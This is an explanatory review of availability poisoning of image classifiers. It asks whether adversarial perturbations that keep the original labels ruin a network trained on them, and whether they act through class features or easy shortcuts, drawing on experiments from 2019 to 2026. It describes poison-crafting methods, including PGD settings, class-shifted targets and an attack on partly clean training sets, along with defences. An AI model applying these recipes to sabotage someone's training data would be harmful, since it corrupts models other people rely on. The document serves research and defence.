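The theorem is about the best classifier for each distribution, which uses every coordinate according to its average and its noise. It doesn't answer the question from the two-coordinate example of whether a real network prefers the fragile features when the visible content also predicts the labels.

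The paper's main purpose is to justify a defence. A poisoned image is at most ε away from the original, so the original is also at most ε away from the poisoned image. Adversarial training on the poisoned images with budget ε considers the worst point within that distance, and the original can't be worse than the worst point. If D is the original distribution and D′ the poisoned one, then for any classifier f

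$$\text{clean loss of } f \text{ on } D\ \le\ \text{adversarial loss of } f \text{ on } D'$$

The inequality doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the perturbations. It can fail if the victim's budget is smaller than the attacker's, and the bound becomes looser as the victim's budget grows. In the example with reversed coordinates, the best robust linear classifier gives the weak coordinates zero weight and has a clean accuracy of 84.1% regardless of how many there are.

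### Random targets with the original labels

Renaming the classes can't turn a poison with the original labels into the random-target set. Suppose the attack pushes one picture of a dog towards "ship" and another towards "cat". The random-target set labels them "ship" and "cat", but the poison labels both "dog", and renaming would give both the same new label. The random-target model's score of 63.3% is therefore no basis for predicting the poison's effect.

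The feature account makes a less exact prediction for random targets. The features that the attack adds are almost unrelated to the original label, while the visible content still predicts it well, so a new model should mostly ignore the perturbations and learn from that content. It would lose the help of fragile features but would not learn to associate them with the wrong classes. Its clean accuracy might be near the 85.4% that a model reached on the robust dataset, where only robust features were supposed to be useful. That is a rough estimate at best, but it is far above 16.2%.

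The two-coordinate example leads to the same conclusion for simple learners. If each point's target is +1 or −1 at random, a point of class +1 ends up with a v of either 0.15 or −0.05, so the sign of v matches the label only half the time. The sign of u still matches it 90% of the time, so a learner that has to pick one of the two signs will pick u's and score 90% on clean points.

A more flexible learner could still misclassify every clean point. It could treat each value of v separately, learn to predict +1 at −0.05 and −1 at 0.05, and fit all the training points. Clean points have exactly those two values with the opposite labels, so it would get them all wrong. This only happens because v has no noise, but it shows that a feature with no simple correlation with the label can still cause a network to misclassify clean data.

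Neither Tao and colleagues nor Fowl and colleagues reports a test of random targets with the original labels. The closest evidence is a comparison by Fowl and colleagues on the full ImageNet dataset, where untargeted perturbations of 8/255 left clean accuracy at 36.6% and fixed targets left it at 1.5%. They noticed that untargeted attacks tend to push images into a fairly small number of classes. They guess that such perturbations don't help a network tell the labels apart, so the network ignores them.

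This fits the prediction only loosely, because the class an untargeted attack reaches still depends partly on the original label. A proper test would choose the target classes at random and keep everything else the same.

### From 2019 to early 2021

A poison that covers a whole training set and keeps the labels already existed when Nakkiran wrote the addendum. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) presented one in May 2019, the same month the relabelling experiments appeared. Its basic method, later known as DeepConfuse, tackles the two-level problem directly rather than starting from adversarial examples. It trains a second network, the noise generator, to produce a perturbation for each image within a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

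1. Train a stand-in victim on images with the generator's current noise, and save its parameters at every step.
2. Return to each saved step and let the stand-in take one trial step on the noisy images.
3. Adjust the generator so that the stand-in would have a higher loss on clean images after that trial step.
4. Start again with a new stand-in, for 500 rounds.

The generator is optimized only one training step ahead at a time, which avoids tracing each pixel's effect through all of training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.032 (about 8/255), the clean accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 77.3% to 28.8%. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.3, it fell from 99.3% to 0.25%.

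Feng and colleagues also tried to control which wrong answers the victim gave. They trained the generator so that the victim would classify each MNIST digit as the next one, and it did so 79.7% of the time. Nakkiran predicted this kind of shift three months later, but in Nakkiran's argument it follows from an ordinary attack, whereas Feng and colleagues had to optimise for it. They also had a different explanation, as they thought that the victim overfits to the noise. They found that a CIFAR-10 victim given only the noise for each test image still predicted the correct class 73% of the time.

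The ordinary attack is also far faster. When Tao and colleagues timed both methods on CIFAR-10, the noise generator took 7,412 minutes, or about five days, while training a standard classifier and running a targeted attack against it took 38.5 minutes.

Nakkiran's addendum contained no experiment, and the idea seems to have attracted little attention for more than a year. Tao and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in February 2021, titled *Provable Defense against Delusive Poisoning*. In the later version, they include the fixed-target poison among five simple attacks used to test their defence, and say that Nakkiran had mentioned it but that no one had explored it further. They also describe Fowl and colleagues' June 2021 work as concurrent. Fowl and colleagues connect their poison to the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, and do not cite Nakkiran.

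## Did the predicted poison work?

The poison worked, and on CIFAR-10 it did more damage than the 2019 scores implied. Fowl and colleagues trained new networks on adversarial examples that kept their original labels. These networks classified only 6% to 7% of ordinary test images correctly, which is worse than guessing.

### An ordinary attack in place of the two-level problem

Fowl and colleagues avoid the repeated training that the two-level problem calls for by replacing the victim's parameters with θ\*, the parameters of a crafting model that they train once on clean images and then leave alone. Their untargeted poison makes the crafting model's loss on the correct label as high as possible:

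$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta^{*}, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Their class-targeted poison makes the loss for a different label, g(y), as low as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta^{*}, x+\delta, g(y))\right]$$

The function g gives every class its own target, as the renaming argument requires. On CIFAR-10 it shifts each class number by three, so the attack pushes airplanes towards "cat" and cats towards "frog". In both versions the images keep their original labels.

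Because θ\* stays fixed, the problem splits into a separate attack on each image, and PGD can solve each attack approximately. Generating the poison requires one ordinary training run plus one pass over the images for every PGD step.

Both formulas are used to find perturbations that fool an existing model. Neither includes the victim, which is a new model trained on the perturbed data, so they don't guarantee that the perturbations will harm it. The relabelling experiments give the reason to expect harm.

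The main CIFAR-10 poison uses a ResNet-18 as the crafting model, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 250 steps of PGD. The attack also uses data augmentation, computing its gradients on randomly altered copies of the image. Victims commonly crop and flip their training images at random, so a perturbation that only worked at one exact position could lose its effect. The victims train from scratch.

### How much accuracy the victims lost

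The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.56% |
| With random noise | 90.52% |
| Untargeted poison | 6.25% |
| Class-targeted poison | 7.25% |

Random noise lowers the victim's accuracy by about four percentage points and the poisons lower it by 87 or 88, so the direction of the perturbations must matter far more than their presence. The poisoned victims' scores are also well below the 10% expected from guessing. With 10,000 test images, chance typically shifts a guesser's score by only about 0.3 points. A victim that scores 6.25% has therefore learned something about the test images but associates it with the wrong labels.

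The order of the two poisons in the table is weak evidence of which is stronger. Fowl and colleagues note in an appendix that their untargeted figures come from one of the better-performing sets of poisons, so 6.25% somewhat overstates how well the untargeted poison typically works.

The poison gets stronger when PGD runs for longer. Clean accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps and 9.87% with 100. The extra steps more likely help by strengthening the wrong class's features after the prediction has changed than by fooling the crafting model on more images, since Nakkiran's attack fooled its model on 99.6% of images after only ten steps with the same budget. If so, the share of images that fool the crafting model is a poor guide to how well a poison will work.

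On ImageNet, the class-targeted poison worked much better than the untargeted one. A model trained on clean images reached 66.56% accuracy, compared with 36.63% for one trained on the untargeted poison and 1.45% for one trained on the class-targeted poison. Fowl and colleagues think this is probably because untargeted attacks push most images into too few classes for the perturbations to help predict the labels. The class-targeted attack avoids this by giving every class its own target. An accuracy of 1.45% is above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but a classifier that poor has no practical use. The group released its poisoned copy of the dataset, ImageNet-P, so that others could test how well this kind of protection holds up.

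### What the victims had learned

A large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the poison works for the reason Nakkiran gave. Fowl and colleagues ran several further tests relevant to that explanation.

The first test compared the victim's accuracy on its own training images with and without the perturbations. The victim classified 99.99% of the poisoned images correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals, about the same as on the test set. An ordinary overfitted model does well on the images it trained on and worse on new ones. This victim does badly even on its training images once the perturbations are removed, although a person can hardly tell a poisoned image from its original. Its decisions must therefore depend almost entirely on the perturbations.

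Meaningless perturbations could produce the same result. If someone put a faint dot in a different place for each class, a network could fit the training set by detecting the dots and then fail on images without them. The victim's mistakes are more informative. If Nakkiran's argument is right, a victim of the class-targeted poison should call real frogs "cat". Fowl and colleagues found that victims do confuse the classes the attack paired. A network that had only learned to detect dots would not be expected to favor those particular mistakes.

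In the relabelling test, the group kept the untargeted poison's images and replaced each label with the crafting model's predicted class. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, so a network can still learn from the perturbed images. The size of the recovery is less informative, because with an untargeted attack the images' visible content can also help.

The new network reached 78.98% with one-hot labels, which give only the predicted class, and 75.69% with soft labels, which give the crafting model's probability for every class. Soft labels contain much more information about the crafting model, so they would probably help if the new network mainly benefited from copying that model. The network did slightly worse with them, but a three-point gap is too small to support a strong conclusion.

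The poison's effect also depends on the model used to craft it. When Fowl and colleagues used a robust model, the victim still reached 81.79% accuracy. That is nearly nine points below the result for random noise, so these perturbations do some harm, but far less than those from a standard model. The feature account predicts this, but the reason could also be that the attack works less well against a robust model. The two explanations are hard to separate because a robust model resists attack largely by not relying on fragile features.

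### Which labels the cat test contained

The most direct evidence that perturbations can teach a class comes from the test in which a network recognised cats without training on any pictures of them. The test uses the class-targeted images but changes each image's label to the target class. The table shows three of the ten classes.

| Picture | Attack pushes it towards | Label in the cat test | Label in the poison |
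|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Cat | "Cat" | "Airplane" |
| Cat (removed for the test) | Frog | "Frog" | "Cat" |
| Frog | Truck | "Truck" | "Frog" |

So the training set still contained the label "cat", on perturbed airplanes, but no pictures of cats and no images with the label "frog".

If the remaining images kept their original labels instead, the training set would contain neither pictures of cats nor the label "cat". By the renaming argument, a network trained on that set should still learn to pick out real cats, but it should tend to call them "airplane". Fowl and colleagues used the shifted labels, which give the network the right name for the pattern, so its accuracy on real cats shows what it has learned.

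### Measured and predicted accuracies

Only the class-targeted poison meets the conditions of the renaming argument. The 2019 scores correctly predicted the direction of its effect, but not the size.

| Crafting model | Clean accuracy predicted from 2019 scores | Clean accuracy measured in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.2% (Ilyas and colleagues' set) or 40.4% (Nakkiran's ℓ∞ set) | 7.25% |
| Robust | 65.5% (Ilyas and colleagues' set) | 81.79% |

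The standard model's poison was stronger than predicted and the robust model's was weaker. The experiments differed in several ways: Ilyas and colleagues used a much smaller perturbation budget, ran 100 steps instead of 250, crafted the poison with a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18, and trained their new models without augmentation. So the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

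Nakkiran's set is closer to the 2021 poison because it has the same budget, yet it predicts a much milder effect. The most obvious difference is that Nakkiran's attack ran for only ten steps. The figures are 40.4% for ten steps, 16.53% for 50, 9.87% for 100, and 6% to 7% for 250. The first is a prediction from another group's experiment, so this isn't a controlled series, but the trend suggests that a longer attack could account for much of the gap.

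For the robust crafting models, how the victims were trained may explain part of the difference. A victim that learns little from the perturbations has to rely on visible content, so its accuracy depends on how well its training uses that content.

The experiment also supports Nakkiran's expectation that other rearrangements of the classes would work, because the 2021 poison moved each class by three places, while the 2019 datasets all moved them by one.

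The prediction doesn't cover the untargeted poison because, as with random targets, no renaming of the classes turns it into its relabelled version. Only an experiment could show that it works on CIFAR-10. The class that the attack pushes an image towards still depends partly on what the image shows, and with only ten classes this may make the added features consistent enough for a victim model to learn.

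### Do the figures hold up?

Later groups have rebuilt the poison many times, usually as a baseline for their own poisons. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) tested both versions. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) tested the class-targeted version with a budget about three times as large and averaged the results over ten runs. The most recent results come from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Every victim in the table is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with all training images perturbed.

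| Study | ℓ∞ budget | Trained on clean images | Trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | 8/255 | 94.56% | 6.25% untargeted, 7.25% class-targeted |
| Wang and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.5% | 9.6% untargeted, 9.5% class-targeted |
| Yu and Sakuma | 25/255 | 94.1% | 8.2% class-targeted |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8/255 | 94.45% | 11.21% |

Later studies have also found that accuracy collapses, but at the original budget it fell close to chance rather than clearly below it. The repeats may have been slightly weaker because the original untargeted figure was a favourable one, and because a group that wants to show the strength of its own poison has little incentive to get the best out of an older method. The studies are also not all independent, since two researchers worked on both the 2024 and 2026 papers.

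An accuracy near 10% is not enough to determine what the victim has learned. A victim could score 10% by guessing at random, or by giving the right label to 10% of images and the shifted label to 70%. Counting the labels each victim gives, as the original confusion test did, would distinguish the two cases. These replications confirm the headline accuracy but do not repeat the tests that connect it to class features.

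A refined version of the poison gives a less ambiguous result. Chen and colleagues (2023) made adversarial poisons using several saved checkpoints of the crafting model instead of only the final one. When Wang and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy fell to 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the victim must distinguish many of the classes but mislabel them.

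The gap between the two versions on ImageNet also appears on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Wang and colleagues measured 77.4% accuracy there after training on clean images, 42.7% with the untargeted poison and 3.2% with the class-targeted one. The untargeted poison leaves the victim about 55% of its clean accuracy on both datasets. The close match is probably a coincidence, but the CIFAR-100 result shows that the weakness isn't peculiar to ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues got 3.73% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that they used the class-targeted poison.

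Results on larger images are less extreme than the original 1.45%. Wang and colleagues found that the class-targeted poison lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 11.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 66.2% to 11.5% on a version of Mini-ImageNet, two smaller datasets drawn from ImageNet. Yu and Sakuma used a larger budget, but accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 21.8% on part of a 100-class subset. The losses are still heavy, but they come from different data and don't directly test the figure for the full dataset.

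### Victims unlike the crafting model

If the poison works by adding features the crafting model relies on, it should do the most harm to models that learn the same features. Zhu and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 poison made with a ResNet-18.

| Victim | Trained on clean images | Trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 11.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.16% | 11.66% |
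| DenseNet-121 | 94.91% | 11.80% |
| Wide ResNet | 96.03% | 11.28% |
| Vision transformer | 90.92% | 24.21% |
| LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network | 80.68% | 31.38% |
| Three-layer fully connected network | 62.12% | 61.03% |
| Two-layer fully connected network | 56.15% | 55.78% |

The four deep convolutional networks do almost equally badly. The vision transformer and LeNet-5 keep more of their accuracy, while the fully connected networks, which have no convolutional filters, lose about one point or less. A different poison that Zhu and colleagues designed, with the same budget, brings the fully connected networks down to 14.16% and 17.82%, so they are not immune to small perturbations. More likely, they don't learn the fragile features that a ResNet-18 uses, and so learn little from its adversarial examples. This agrees with the 2019 finding that designs that were fooled more often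 also learned more from the fixed-target set. A poisoner who relies on one crafting model therefore gets much less protection against victims of a very different design.

The poison's effect also depends on how the victim learns. In contrastive learning, a network first trains without labels by learning to match altered copies of the same image. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from the network's features. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods, using the poisoned images in both stages.

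| Data | Clean images | Untargeted poison | Class-targeted poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7–92.3% | 31.5–44.0% | 48.4–53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.7–67.9% | 9.8–14.0% | 25.6–28.8% |

Both poisons still do serious damage to networks trained without labels, although on CIFAR-10 these networks keep far more accuracy than ordinary victims. The untargeted poison is now the stronger one, even on CIFAR-100, where it was much weaker against ordinary training. This fits Fowl and colleagues' explanation of their ImageNet result. An ordinary victim can ignore perturbations that don't help predict the labels, but a network trained without labels has no information about which ones those are.

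## Does the poison act through class features or through easy shortcuts?

A poison doesn't need class features, because a meaningless pattern can also work. But adversarial poisons seem to contain class features, and these features explain several results that a meaningless pattern would not.

Fowl and colleagues favour the class-feature account, in which the attack adds real features of another class and the victim model learns to associate them with the wrong label. In the shortcut account of Yu and colleagues, the perturbations only need to predict the label and be easier to learn than the image content. The model relies on them and then fails on clean images, which lack them.

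The two accounts overlap. If every picture labelled "airplane" contains cat features, those features are also a shortcut, since they predict the training labels but mislead on ordinary images. Researchers also use the word "shortcut" inconsistently. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) pushes each class towards a shifted class, much like the class-targeted poison, and calls the result a shortcut. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reserves the word for patterns made without gradients. The accounts differ on whether the pattern in an adversarial poison helps identify a class in clean images.

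Some tests can't settle whether a poison acts through class features or easy shortcuts, because both accounts predict the same result. For example, *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) studied poisons that add the same perturbation to every image of a class. When the researchers added one class's perturbation to test images of another class, the victim models predicted the class the perturbation came from.

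The two explanations predict different results on clean images. A victim model that has learned a meaningless pattern should not systematically mistake cats for airplanes, and should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, or more if it has also learned some visible content. A new model trained with every label shifted by one class should also score near chance. A victim that has learned class features should confuse the classes that the attack paired, can score below chance, and should recover after relabelling. The adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues showed all three effects.

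### Noise that poisons without class content

Yu and colleagues arrived at the shortcut explanation by studying the perturbations without the images. They gave each perturbation its image's label and trained simple models to predict it. If a linear model can predict the labels, the perturbations are linearly separable.

| What the model trained on (CIFAR-10) | Linear model, training accuracy | Two-layer network, training accuracy |
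|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Class-targeted adversarial perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| Error-minimising perturbations | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising perturbations in 2021. Their method adjusts the images to lower the training loss, so the victim model has little left to learn. An untargeted adversarial attack does the opposite and raises the loss, but a linear model can also separate error-minimising perturbations.

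To test whether separable noise is enough to make a poison work, Yu and colleagues generated noise unrelated to the images. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a point near that corner for every image in the class. They then expanded each coordinate into an 8×8-pixel patch and scaled the result down to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.3, which is below the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

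A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise had a clean accuracy of 13.54%. The noise took less than three seconds to make, compared with more than an hour for adversarial perturbations. Without the patches, the noise was a poor poison, and accuracy stayed high when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images. The noise therefore needs some local structure to work as a poison, but it doesn't need features of any real class.

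This shows that a meaningless pattern can poison a network, but not that adversarial poisons work the same way. The class-feature account also predicts that class-targeted perturbations will be separable, because perturbations that push all airplanes towards "cat" should have something in common.

### Why adversarial noise predicts the label

Adversarial noise can be separable even if the crafting model has learned nothing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, prove this for two classes and a two-layer network with random weights. The network computes f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx), where W and a are its weights and σ sets negative values to zero. One step of an untargeted attack on an image x with label y = ±1 adds a multiple of

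$$r_x=-c_x\,y\,\nabla f(x),\qquad \nabla f(x)=W^{\top}D_x\,a$$

where c_x is a positive number and D_x keeps only the hidden units that are active for x. About half of them are active for any image, so the gradients for different images all point partly in the direction of Wᵀa. Multiplying by −y then puts the noise for the two classes on opposite sides of a plane.

In a simplified calculation, where each hidden unit is on or off at random, the inner product of ∇f(x) and Wᵀa has an average of 1/2 and a variance of

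$$\frac{5}{4m}+\frac{1}{d}+\frac{2}{md}$$

for d inputs and m hidden units. With 3,072 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the standard deviation is about 0.04. A negative value, which would put the noise on the wrong side, is more than 12 standard deviations from the average. The full proof drops the simplification and also covers wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

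A random network has no cat or dog features to put into the noise. The noise is still separable because the attack computes the noise's direction from the correct label. Separability is therefore poor evidence that the noise contains class features.

Separability is also a poor guide to how strong a poison will be. Zhang and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, noise made with a robust model was considerably more separable than noise made with a standard one. But Fowl and colleagues found that a robust crafting model makes a much weaker poison. The number of PGD steps had little effect on separability, though it has a large effect on the poison's strength. These comparisons combine different models and attacks, but both are evidence against separability as the main explanation.

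### Does linear separability do the damage?

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that the autoregressive poison is effective even though its perturbations are not linearly separable. This poison computes the noise at each pixel from the noise at neighbouring pixels, using a different rule for each class. A linear model fits only 39.58% of the perturbations, a lower share than for clean images, yet the victim's accuracy falls to 13.77%. A small convolutional network can separate the perturbations easily. This result disproves the idea that a shortcut has to be linear, but it fits a broader account in which the pattern only has to be easy for the victim to learn.

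The group also tried to undo the poisons by removing linear patterns. They trained a linear model on the poisoned images, which gave one vector of pixel weights for each of the ten classes, and removed those ten directions from every image. Then they trained a new ResNet-18 on the resulting images.

| Training set | Linear fit to perturbations alone | Linear fit to whole images | Victim's clean accuracy | After removing linear patterns |
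|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | – | 53.9% | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 100% | 62.4% | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 25.8% | 88.0% |
| One random noise pattern per class | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 90.4% |
| Autoregressive poison | 39.6% | 54.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

Removing linear patterns almost completely undoes the two meaningless linear poisons but barely helps against the adversarial one. This may be because the adversarial perturbations are easy to separate on their own, but once they are added to the images, a linear model gains less than nine points over clean data (third column). *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposed in 2023 using simple networks to detect poisoned data, which they fit unusually well. An adversarial poison would be harder to detect this way.

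Zhu and colleagues got a similar result in 2026. A linear model fitted 57.0% of the images in their adversarial poison, compared with 48.0% of clean images.

Zhu and colleagues also compared separability with the accuracy lost to nine poisons. The rank correlation was 0.03 for the perturbations alone and 0.28 for the poisoned images. They propose using mutual information instead, meaning how much information a network's features of a clean image carry about its features of the poisoned version. The drop in mutual information had a correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy, or 0.70 without random noise, which does almost no harm. This is still much better than separability, but it doesn't decide between the two accounts, because under either one the victim model's features of a poisoned image should differ greatly from its features of the clean original.

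### What the victim's features are good for

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested whether a poisoned network had learned anything useful about real images. They froze all its layers except the last and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy was 35.97% when starting from an untrained network, 43.31% from a network trained on the synthetic noise poison, and 69.99% from one trained on the adversarial poison, the highest for any of the eleven poisons they tested.

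These are the best results from any point in training, which makes some of the poisons look better than they would at the end of training. Random noise with one pattern per class reached 66.79% only with features from early in training, and those features got worse as training continued. With the adversarial poison, the features kept improving to the end, even though the victim model classified only about 8% of clean images correctly. This suggests that the victim had learned to distinguish real classes but attached the wrong labels to them.

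The test doesn't show whether these features came from the perturbations or from the visible content. It is also a weak defence, since Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% accuracy by training a network from scratch on about the same number of clean images.

The order in which victim models learn is a problem for the simplest shortcut account. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) measured clean accuracy throughout training. A model trained on their adversarial poison reached 57.3% after eight passes through the data, then fell to 8.15%. If the perturbations were easier to learn than the image content, accuracy should have stayed low from the start, as it did with the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues.

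Random noise with one pattern per class also let its victim reach 66.58% before accuracy collapsed, so the early peak is not evidence for class features. Across 25 poisons, those that the victims fitted sooner tended to have lower peaks. How quickly a victim learns the pattern seems to affect the peak whether or not the pattern contains class features.

One result in the 2022 paper is hard to explain with the class-feature account. An attack that recoloured and warped images as well as changing individual pixels fooled four ordinary networks on an average of 91% of images, about the same as the 250-step PGD attack. But it hardly worked as a poison, leaving accuracy at 80%. If transfer always indicated shared class features, the attack should have produced a strong poison.

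A likely explanation is that the transfer score counted every misclassification, regardless of the predicted class. An attack can fool many networks by damaging the features of the correct class without adding those of a particular wrong class. Such changes would not help a victim model predict the labels.

### Defences as tests of the mechanism

Fowl and colleagues trained victims on the class-targeted poison with seven possible defences.

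| Defence | What it does during training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Recomputes perturbations against the current model | 83.01% |
| Noisy gradients | Limits the size of each gradient and adds noise | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| Cutmix | Pastes part of one image into another | 10.09% |
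| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise of up to 8/255 | 6.55% |

The weak defences rule out some kinds of shortcut. If the victim relied on an exact code in the pixel values, random noise of the same size as the poison should have disrupted it. Cutout should have disrupted a mark in one place. The pattern must therefore be spread across the image and fairly hard to disrupt. Both class features and the patches in the synthetic noise could fit this description.

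In the 2023 experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, adversarial training restored accuracy to 85.3% for the adversarial poison, 86.2% for the synthetic noise and 84.1% for the autoregressive poison, compared with 87.2% on clean data. This would be expected if the victim relies on fragile features, but adversarial training also stops a model from using small, meaningless patterns, so the result favours neither account.

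How well adversarial training works depends on the size of the poison's changes. It gave only 11.8% accuracy against a poison that makes a large change to one pixel, the same pixel for every image in a class. Removing linear patterns raised accuracy against that poison to 87.9%. For the adversarial poison, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training with half the poison's budget still undid the damage, but training with a quarter of it did not.

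Zhu and colleagues' results for two newer defences are also hard to interpret. One defence, UEraser, makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. It restored accuracy to about 93% for the autoregressive poison but only 70.65% for the adversarial one. The gap could mean that class features are harder to remove than meaningless patterns, or it may only reflect how well each poison withstands defences in general, since two error-minimising poisons designed to withstand adversarial training resisted UEraser equally well.

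The other, ISS, compresses the images. A model trained on compressed images containing the adversarial poison reached 82.50% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.71% for compressed clean images. Compression lowers a clean model's accuracy by about 12 points, so it removes useful fine detail along with the poison. This fits the idea that the perturbations use the same kind of detail as real class features, but again doesn't prove it.

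### When some of the data are clean

The poison loses most of its effect if a small part of the training set is clean. Fowl and colleagues compared victim models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data with victim models trained on only the clean part.

| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, whole mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
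| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

With 10% clean data on CIFAR-10, adding the poisoned images raises accuracy by three points, while adding the same number of clean images would have raised it by about twelve. The poison therefore removes most of the benefit of training on the images it modifies, but it does little harm to what the victim model learns from the clean ones.

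Under the simplest class-feature account, the victim should do worse on these mixtures than it does. Nine in ten images would teach it to give cat features the wrong label, which should outweigh the clean cats. A meaningless shortcut would cause no such conflict, because the victim could use the pattern when it is present and the visible content when it is not. The mixtures therefore fit the shortcut account better.

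The class-feature account can explain these results if the victim learns to use features in combination. It would label a picture with cat features "airplane" if the picture looks like an airplane, and "cat" if it looks like a cat. It would learn the second rule only from clean images. The effect also occurs with synthetic noise. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a victim with 10% clean data reached 85.3% accuracy with adversarial perturbations and 85.7% with synthetic noise.

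Poisoning a single class has a similar result. When Zhu and colleagues perturbed only the airplanes in CIFAR-10 with the adversarial method, accuracy on clean airplanes fell from 95.9% to 0.2%. The average for the other nine classes was 95.3%, slightly higher than without the poison. If the victim model had classified every image of one other class as an airplane, that average could not have exceeded 88.9%. So clean, correctly labelled examples were enough to protect whichever class the attack pushed the airplanes towards.

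Yu and Sakuma suggest that mixtures of clean and poisoned images are hard to poison because the victim's training lowers the loss on its clean images, while the poisoner wants a high loss on new images of the same kind. Their attack first trains a deliberately bad model on the clean images and randomly mislabelled copies of the images it will poison. It then adjusts the perturbations so that training on the mixture moves the victim's parameters towards those of the bad model. With about three times the usual perturbation budget, this lowered accuracy by more than 30% on partly clean training sets, which none of the seven other methods they tested could do.

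## What does the result show about features people cannot see?

People often draw three conclusions from the relabelling experiments. There is good evidence for the first two, that ordinary photographs contain patterns which predict the class but which people can't see, and that standard models rely on these patterns. The third, that the patterns are real properties of the world and not a product of one way of training, is still disputed.

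### Invisible patterns in ordinary photographs

The fixed-target result supports the existence claim because the test images are unmodified. Whatever the new model learned must already be present in those photographs, so the attack can't have created it.

Another 2019 comment in *Distill* describes an experiment without any adversarial attack. Researchers trained and tested models on ImageNet photographs after applying an extreme high-pass filter, which keeps rapid changes between neighbouring pixels and discards broad areas of light and colour. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the models still picked the right class out of 1,000 about 50% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of models using features that people find incomprehensible.

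The hidden detail in the filtered pictures is invisible only in a fairly weak sense, though. People miss it because it is faint, and stretching the contrast makes it easy to see. Adversarial perturbations often remain meaningless to people even when magnified. For example, people find no meaningful structure at any magnification in a well-known perturbation that makes one network classify a panda as a gibbon, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

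The filtered models also had only fine detail to learn from, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary model uses it. The same comment gives some evidence on whether it does. A standard model withstood broad, gradual perturbations but not finer ones. Adversarial training made the model more resistant to the finer ones but worse at handling some other changes, with accuracy on artificially fogged images falling from 85.7% to 55.3%. A "robust" model is therefore robust to the changes it trained against, but not necessarily to others that people handle easily.

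### Robustness as a human standard

A successful attack shows that a model is sensitive to a pattern, but not that the model benefits from it. The relabelling experiments show that models can benefit from at least some of the perturbations, since new models that learned from them did better on real photographs.

The 43.7% from the fixed-target set doesn't measure how much of a standard model's accuracy depends on such patterns. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by less than five points, so a model can apparently do without most fragile patterns and lose little accuracy, though standard training doesn't discourage it from using them.

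This is the core of their argument that robustness is a human standard. Training uses only images, labels and a loss, so any pattern that predicts the label as well as a tail or a pair of ears lowers the loss just as much. People decide which small changes ought not to matter, based on what they themselves fail to notice. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

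Many methods for explaining an image classifier highlight the pixels that influenced its decision, and some adjust the result so that it looks sensible. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if the model relies on non-robust features, the adjusted picture leaves out some of what the model used, while the unadjusted one means little to people. They conclude that an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if the model is trained to learn features people can recognise.

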